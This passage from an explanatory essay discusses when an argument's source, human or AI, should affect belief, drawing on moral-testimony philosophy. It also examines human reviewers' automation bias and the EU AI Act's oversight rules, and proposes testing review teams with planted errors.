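After the debater's argument: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Even if the two arguments are identical, the reader should be more confident of the conclusion when it comes from the friend. The debater writes more persuasively, but is almost as persuasive when wrong as when right, so the reader learns little from being persuaded.

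Now suppose the reader can check the argument. Assume that every convincing argument for a wrong conclusion contains a flaw, and that the reader never rejects an argument for a right one. The table shows how confident the reader should be after checking and finding no flaw.

| Share of flaws the reader would catch | Friend's argument | Debater's argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
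| Half | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Nine in ten | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A reader who can verify every step of an argument doesn't need to know who wrote it to judge it. But partial checking can increase the difference the source makes. For a sceptical reader with a prior of 0.1, that difference grows from 0.12 with no checking to 0.19 when the reader would catch nine flaws in ten, and it disappears only when the checking is nearly perfect.

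Few moral arguments are proofs, and one can consist entirely of true statements and still leave out something important. The case for keeping the promise to the uncle might omit that the seller needs the extra $100 for rent. Readers can't discover this by checking the sentences they're given, so they have reason to care whether the author looks for considerations on both sides. Hahn and colleagues describe a similar effect in a reference for a university applicant named James. If the referee praises him only for being punctual and polite, he can seem less suitable, depending on how much the referee seems to know.

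The same LLM can resemble either the friend or the debater. If a user asks it to argue for selling at $300, its doing so is no evidence that selling is right. If the user asks what to do, its answer can be evidence, but only if it would probably have given the opposite answer had that been right. ChatGPT did not meet this condition on the trolley problem in December 2022, because its advice changed with the wording of the question.

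### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

On the Bayesian view, a source's reliability is a good reason to believe its conclusion. Many philosophers think moral conclusions are different. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions. He thinks there would be something wrong with simply believing its answers, even if people knew the app was reliable.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) holds that people who defer to others on moral questions lack moral understanding. Someone who learns from a friend that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong without grasping why. For Hills, grasping why is a set of abilities, such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and working out what similar reasons imply in a similar case. Someone who promised to sell an uncle a laptop, and has only been told "keep your promise", may not know what to do if the uncle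 turns out to have lied about why he wanted it. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because somebody told him to, he acts rightly, but not for the reasons that make the action right.

Howell agrees that understanding matters but doesn't think it is the whole explanation. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad. Once the app answers, Urkel can explain his judgments as well as anyone, yet he still seems to lack something. Another imaginary character, Ursula, can't explain her judgments well, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, and Howell finds her admirable. He concludes that deference is a problem because it leaves a belief disconnected from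 the rest of a person's character. You could learn from the app that you ought to help the needy and still feel no inclination to do it.

Howell finds deference less troubling when it helps someone apply values they already have. For example, someone torn between honesty and respect for their parents might ask a priest which of these values matters more in their situation. Howell considers it worse to ask the priest what to value in the first place.

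*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people often rely on others' moral judgment and are right to do so. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. Because they stand to gain from a yes, thinking about it longer might only give them better excuses, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Other people may also have had more practice at applying a moral concept, as some doctors have at reading X-rays. Hills discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones in which a man called Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. Jones argues that he should have believed women who told him certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

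Sliwa has other explanations for the cases that make moral deference look bad. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he needs to ask. A woman who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong is relying on one opinion about a question that divides thoughtful people. She would be just as unwise to rely on one expert about whether a disputed painting was a real Monet. Some people ask for moral advice only so that they can blame someone else later.

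Others agree that deference is less than ideal but don't think people should avoid it. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, objects that people wouldn't necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. Hills also allows that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential.

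In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) tentatively suggests that false moral testimony never justifies a false moral belief, because the hearer always has evidence against it. If that is right, people who act on an AI's bad moral advice can't excuse themselves by saying that the AI is usually reliable.

This debate gives readers no reason to mark down an AI more than a human adviser. If Hills or Howell is right, believing that eating meat is wrong just because a philosopher says so is as defective as believing it just because ChatGPT does. Howell even extends the objection to people who have forgotten their values and adopt a moral belief because they used to hold it. The objection doesn't apply to readers persuaded by an adviser's reasons, because they aren't deferring. If Sliwa is right, people should often defer to someone better placed to judge, but not on a question as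 controversial as whether to push a man off a footbridge. By that standard, the participants who followed a bare recommendation to push were wrong to do so, whichever source it was attributed to.

### Writing without concern for truth

Another objection does apply specifically to LLMs. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Some philosophers think the word fits LLMs, because LLMs generate text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Landes and colleagues agree, and consider it especially inappropriate to defer to an LLM because its advice is not backed by a commitment to truth or any other value.

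They add that this is irrelevant when readers judge the reasons for themselves. Even a liar can make a good point, and a listener who sees that it is good doesn't need to trust the liar. This reply works for the parts of an argument that readers can assess, but not for the 200 patients in the kidney argument, because readers who can't check that figure need a source that is probably right.

Whether a source cares about truth doesn't determine how often it is right, however. A thermometer has no concern for truth, and people are right to believe it. Developers can make a model more accurate without making it care about anything, while a sincere friend may be badly informed. The objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. In practice, it means that readers can't treat an LLM's apparent sincerity as a sign of reliability, as they might a friend's, so they need evidence of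 how well it has performed.

That evidence is harder to get for moral judgment than for facts. Howell discusses the puzzle that you can't check an adviser's record on moral questions without knowing the answers, in which case you may not need the adviser. Howell's solution is to test the adviser on questions you can judge and rely on it for others. But this works only if being right about one kind of question predicts being right about another.

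*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that LLMs can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one, and that good answers to moral questions don't show that a model has the understanding behind a person's good answers. So the British participants who seemed to treat good AI advice as a fluke may have had good reason to, though we would have to test a particular model to find out.

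People can have the same fault. Another of Howell's characters, Sam, wrote one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it, and can argue for either side's verdict on almost any moral issue. A reader who knows this should give Sam's arguments, however persuasive, as little weight as the debater's.

### Label effects that can be justified

The equations describe a source only by how likely it is to offer an argument when the conclusion is right and when the conclusion is wrong, not by whether the source is human. A justified label effect should therefore depend on the source's record and apply equally to humans with the same faults. It should also generally shrink as arguments get easier to check, and disappear when readers can check everything that matters.

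Whether the source should affect people's judgments also depends on what the experimenter asks. The source is relevant to whether a conclusion is true and whether to consult the author again, but much less relevant to whether the reasoning is logical.

Some of the observed effects could meet these conditions. Logg and colleagues' participants were right to give an algorithm's pooled estimate more weight than one person's guess. Participants in the British studies may also have been partly justified in trusting AI advisers less, because that trust was largely about future advice and the human advisers had training and experience.

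In the University of Kent's summary of that research, Jim Everett says that trust also depends on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. Discomfort can be a good reason for distrust, since someone who wants help applying their own values shouldn't rely on an adviser with different ones. But people have to be right about how the AI reasons, and the GPT-3.5 models that Garcia and colleagues tested didn't fit the stereotype of a machine that decides by counting lives.

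The source was not a good reason for participants to be more lenient towards fallacies labelled as human-written. They were judging logic, they could see the flaws in the text, and they couldn't learn anything about an anonymous commenter's record from the word "human". Penalising ChatGPT for arguing either side would be just as hard to defend if readers didn't also penalise a speechwriter who does the same for money. An experimenter could test whether readers are responding to reliability by attributing the same argument to an AI, to a speechwriter hired to defend that side, and to someone who chose the side freely. If they are, they should treat the speechwriter much like an AI that they know was told which side to take.

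People can also be wrong to ignore the source. AdviceAI's record of nonsense should have weakened its influence but had no detectable effect. In the 2023 footbridge experiment, some participants saw a recommendation without an argument. The source should have mattered most to them, since they had no reasons to assess, yet the moral adviser's lead over ChatGPT was no larger among them than among participants who saw the argument.

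## What the findings mean for people who review AI decisions

The participants who kept following AdviceAI after it produced nonsense lost nothing by doing so. Hospitals, courts and AI companies rely on people to notice an AI's mistakes, and these reviewers differ in several ways from survey participants.

### Three kinds of review

AI companies pay some reviewers to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those reviewers prefer. One careless rating does little harm, but if many reviewers prefer polished prose to good reasons, the model will end up writing polished prose.

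Some reviewers approve or reject individual AI decisions before they take effect. For example, a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis, or a benefits officer checks a recommendation to stop someone's payments. If they miss a mistake, it harms a particular person, who may have no other protection.

Auditors read a sample of an AI's reasoning after it has made its decisions. They are too late to help the people affected, but they can spend longer on each case and notice recurring flaws.

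These reviewers usually know they are checking an AI's work. That removes the largest problem in the fallacy experiment, where readers were lenient toward bad arguments they thought a person had written. The problem could return when a colleague signs a report that an AI helped write, because readers were just as lenient toward arguments labeled "human with AI assistance".

Training and high stakes should make professional reviewers more careful than survey participants, but their workload may have the opposite effect. Readers in the fallacy experiment spent a little under a minute on each comment. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Accountability could make reviewers more careful or less,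 since a reviewer who expects blame for overriding the system may find it safer to approve. Errors are also likely to be rarer at work, where someone checking a good system might not see one for days.

### Doctors who rated AI advice lower and followed it anyway

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of it, but half the doctors read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The doctors rated the advice and then made their own diagnoses.

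| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher they rated advice labelled as human | 0.53 points | 0.22 points, not significant |
| How much lower they rated wrong advice | 1.00 points | 0.40 points |
| Effect of the label on correct diagnoses | Not significant | Not significant |
| Misled by both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Misled by neither | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they did not scrutinize it more closely. They marked wrong advice down by about the same amount under either label, and the AI's mistakes still misled them. As in the experiments on moral advice, what people said about the adviser was a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

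Gaube and colleagues call doctors who were always misled "susceptible" and those who never were "critical", but much of this division could be luck. Judging by the percentages, radiologists resisted wrong advice about half the time. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each of the two pieces of wrong advice, a quarter would resist both and a quarter would resist neither, which is close to what happened. Two pieces of wrong advice per doctor are too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

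The experiment also had no group that diagnosed without advice. Both kinds of doctor did much better with accurate advice than with wrong advice, but nobody can say how much of that gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting. Encouragingly, doctors were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong, unlike readers in the fallacy experiment who thought a person had written the comments. A hospital could therefore ask doctors how sure they are and send the doubtful cases to a colleague.

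The radiologists' low opinion of AI may not be typical. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), an experiment with the same two labels, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test whether they would catch errors.

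A review of the medical research, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), found the same split between attitudes and actions. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. But in seven of the 11 studies that measured behavior, expertise had no clear relationship to how clinicians acted on the AI's advice. In the other four, experts followed the advice less often than novices did. Following AI advice less often doesn't make a doctor safer if the doctor rejects good advice as often as bad.

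### An algorithm trained on criminals

Many ethical decisions, unlike X-ray readings, have no right answer. In *Zombies in the Loop*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) put 1,593 US residents in the position of an official who has to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some were recruiters filling a job for which the stranger seemed better suited. Others were prosecutors deciding whose firm to raid, or health officials deciding who would get the next place on a waiting list for kidneys. An adviser told them, without giving reasons, either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. Participants then placed themselves on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger).

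The experimenters varied what participants knew about the adviser. The table shows how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people's answers.

| Adviser | Influence, in points |
|---|---|
| An impartial person | 16.0 |
| An algorithm imitating impartial people | 12.8 |
| An algorithm whose basis nobody knows | 11.0 |
| A convicted criminal | 1.6, not significant |
| An algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 |

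People ignored the criminal, but they followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person. This is worrying for human review, because someone who knows that a system learned from bad examples should be wary of it.

The comparison between the criminal and the algorithm is weaker than it looks. Krügel and colleagues collected all the answers about the algorithm before those about the criminal, so participants were not randomly assigned to an adviser. The criminal's group contained many more men. Adjusting for sex, age and attitudes reduced the difference in influence only from 16 points to 14, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways. Participants may also have assumed that an algorithm would average out the quirks of many criminals, or that nobody would offer officials such a tool unless it worked.

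About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, yet more than half thought most other people would have judged differently. A manager therefore can't find out by asking reviewers whether they defer to an AI.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that this bias can cause. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert, as when a moderator overlooks a threat that the filter did not flag. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a benefits officer stops a payment even though the claimant's file shows that they qualify.

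The term "automation bias" suggests that people defer more to machines than to other people, but several experiments have not found this. Doctors were misled about equally often whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed it no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. People seem to defer to advice in general, so replacing the AI with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

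People also defer selectively. In the second experiment on teachers, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of the prediction's source. *'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust.

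That helps when the AI is wrong and the officer's intuition is right. But if a system and its reviewer share a prejudice, the reviewer will approve the decisions that most need correcting. The same could happen with moral reasoning, because a reviewer who likes the verdict has little reason to look for flaws in the argument.

Reviewers may not improve with practice either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked. People reviewing moral decisions also rarely get the feedback that the forecasters had.

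### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing, courts and public benefits. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

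These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

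Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output. People can also easily recognize a bias in others and exempt themselves, like the participants who thought advice influenced everyone else.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require such tests. In a policy brief written while the Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) argued that people should oversee an AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm. His claim that the Act gave no consideration to human error was an overstatement, because the European Commission had already warned against relying too much on AI. However, that warning is a much weaker safeguard than testing whether overseers catch errors.

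### Green's criticism and some replies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe.

Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around this by having somebody sign off on each decision. Others let officials override the algorithm, but Green cites evidence that people often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. The most demanding policies call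 for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Loomis* illustrates the second flaw. The court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway. He adds that making a person responsible for the final decision shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to a relatively powerless employee.

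He proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies justify in writing why it is suitable, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Oversight sometimes works. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Dutch police officers didn't follow their system blindly either. But an agency that hasn't checked its own oversight can't assume from these cases that it works.

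Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who could lose their benefits may want to explain their circumstances to an official who can respond and is accountable for the decision. Green accepts that governments shouldn't simply leave such decisions to algorithms, but he objects that they claim human review protects against errors without having shown that it does.

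His evidence also comes mostly from algorithms that produce scores, matches or predictions. A judge can't find a contradiction in a risk score of 7, but an LLM's written reasons can contain visible mistakes. Readers in the fallacy experiment noticed many of these mistakes when the reasoning was labelled as AI-produced. That is a good reason to hope that people will review reasoning better than they review scores, but it doesn't yet show that they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly change how closely doctors followed an AI's suggestions. The same paper describes a study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations.

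Green's criticism also applies only to people who judge single decisions as the algorithm makes them. It doesn't apply directly to auditors, and an agency that followed his proposal would need audits to get the evidence he asks for.

### Hiding the source

Keeping reviewers from knowing that an AI wrote something would prevent that knowledge from biasing them, but the gain would probably be small. In the fallacy experiment, readers who saw no label were only slightly better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones than readers who saw the AI label, and the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the label from the radiologists would have removed the penalty in their ratings, but it probably wouldn't have improved their diagnoses.

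Hiding the source of an answer makes the most sense for reviewers whose ratings a company uses to train its model. The company could mix human answers with the model's and leave both unlabeled. Reviewers might still recognize the AI's answers by their style, as most participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study did.

Hiding the source could do harm when reviewers are approving decisions. A reviewer who knows that a system tends to invent details about patients knows to check those details. Article 14 also calls for overseers to understand the system's limitations, and they can't use that understanding if they don't know which cases it handled.

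### Judging the case first

Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the AI's. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, while an automatic recommendation can lead them to settle on a diagnosis and then look for signs that support it. The researchers suggest showing the AI's advice only on request, but did not test this.

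Whether people decide before or after reading advice may matter in ethics too. People in Wolff's last experiment had already decided when they read the advice, and they resisted it much more than people in the American footbridge experiments, who read the advice first.

However, people who have already committed to a judgment may reject good advice as well as bad. If reviewers mostly accept advice that matches what they already think, as the Dutch officers did, the AI will rarely correct their mistakes. An agency should therefore count how often reviewers change a wrong decision after seeing the AI's, as well as how often they resist a wrong recommendation. Judging every case twice also takes time, so the method suits audits and serious decisions better than a moderator's long queue.

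Having a person decide first and a machine correct the decision may help with motives as well as attention. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) compared people who made a decision that a machine could correct with people who could correct a machine's decision. Those who were supposed to correct the machine took advantage of its bad decisions instead. In a seminar on this and related research, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". The paper favours letting the human decide and the machine correct.

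### Scoring the reasons separately

If reviewers can only mark "approve" or "reject" on a form, auditors can't tell from it whether they checked the argument or just liked the conclusion. Reviewers could instead score the reasoning and the verdict separately, and name any flaws they find. Auditors would then have a record of good verdicts reached for bad reasons, which may be early signs of trouble in other cases.

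Giving an AI's verdict and its reasons separate scores doesn't guarantee that reviewers judge them separately. If people justify advice only after following it, as Krügel and colleagues suspected in the 2023 footbridge experiment, reviewers may give a high score to the reasons for any verdict they accept. None of these experiments tested whether separate scores help people find more errors.

A team can test whether its reviewers judge the reasoning separately from the verdict by giving them bad arguments for verdicts they agree with and good arguments for verdicts they oppose. If reviewers score the reasoning according to whether they agree with the verdict, and not by the quality of the argument, a separate score for the reasoning gives the team no new information.

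### An LLM as second reader

An LLM could also check the reasoning, and it would not get tired. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested were less affected by authorship labels than people were, but the models' average ratings did not separate good arguments from bad ones any better than the average ratings of people who saw the AI label.

| Judge | Gap between sound and fallacious comments |
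|---|---|
| People, AI label | 1.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all labels | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2, all labels | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all labels | 0.66 |

Newer models may do better. A model that uses only the middle of the scale can have a small gap and still rank the comments well. A team should test the model it plans to use on cases like the ones the team handles.

The benefit also depends on whether the LLM and the reviewer miss different errors. If each misses half and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only a quarter, but if they miss the same ones, the LLM adds nothing. Nahar and colleagues found signs that people and models had different weaknesses across the eight types of fallacy, which is encouraging. An LLM from the same family as the model under review might fail to notice the kinds of errors that model makes.

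The LLM's comments are also advice from an AI, so reviewers may defer to them. Reviewers should record their own assessment before seeing the comments, and the team should check how reviewers respond when the LLM wrongly labels an argument as sound.

### Measuring a team with planted errors

Any of these remedies could fail in a particular workplace, but a team can test them by planting known errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. The X-ray experiment did this on a small scale, with two wrong pieces of advice among eight. Gaube and colleagues also suggest using a library of test cases to show doctors a system's strengths and weaknesses before they start working with it.

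A transplant service might use an AI to recommend which patient should get the next kidney and give a paragraph of reasons. Reviewers would rate the reasoning from 1 to 7, approve or reject the recommendation, and name any flaw. The service could take 80 old cases and plant a flaw in the reasons for 40 of them. In some, the reasons would contradict each other. In others, they would state a fact that the patient's file doesn't support or leave out a fact that must count under the service's own rules. Utilitarians and deontologists could agree that all of these are mistakes.

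The service tests its ordinary procedure, then tries two changes with a new set of 80 cases each time. First it warns reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Then it replaces the warning with a checklist that requires reviewers to compare each factual claim with the file. All the results here are invented.

| | Ordinary review | Warning | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, sound reasoning | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
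| Average rating, faulty reasoning | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Sensitivity to reasoning quality | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Faulty recommendations rejected, out of 40 | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| Planted flaws correctly named, out of 40 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Sound recommendations rejected, out of 40 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The checklist made reviewers better at telling good reasoning from bad, while the warning only made them harsher. With the warning, they rejected 20 faulty recommendations instead of 14, but they also rejected six more sound ones and found no more flaws. A manager who counted only the rejected faulty recommendations would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

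The test also gives the service an idea of how many real flaws it is missing:

estimated real flaws = flaws found / share of planted flaws found

Under ordinary review, reviewers found 12 of the 40 planted flaws, or 30%. If they also found six real flaws in 500 recommendations, the estimated total is 6 / 0.3 = 20 real flaws, so reviewers missed about 14. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 40 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 16% to 44%, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 14 and 38.

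Forty flaws per procedure are enough to detect an improvement as large as the checklist's. The service would need about 350 flaws per procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%. Judging individual reviewers also takes many cases. Someone who catches half of all flaws will usually catch between 6 and 14 out of 20, so a reviewer who catches 8 may be just as good as a colleague who catches 12.

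The service should use closed cases, so that a planted error can't affect a real patient if a reviewer approves it. It should also tell reviewers that tests happen, without saying which cases are tests, and show them afterwards what they missed, which would give them feedback that moral decisions rarely provide. If half of the cases they see are faulty, reviewers may become more suspicious than in ordinary work. Mixing a few planted cases in with many real ones would give a more realistic result, but collecting enough of them could take months.
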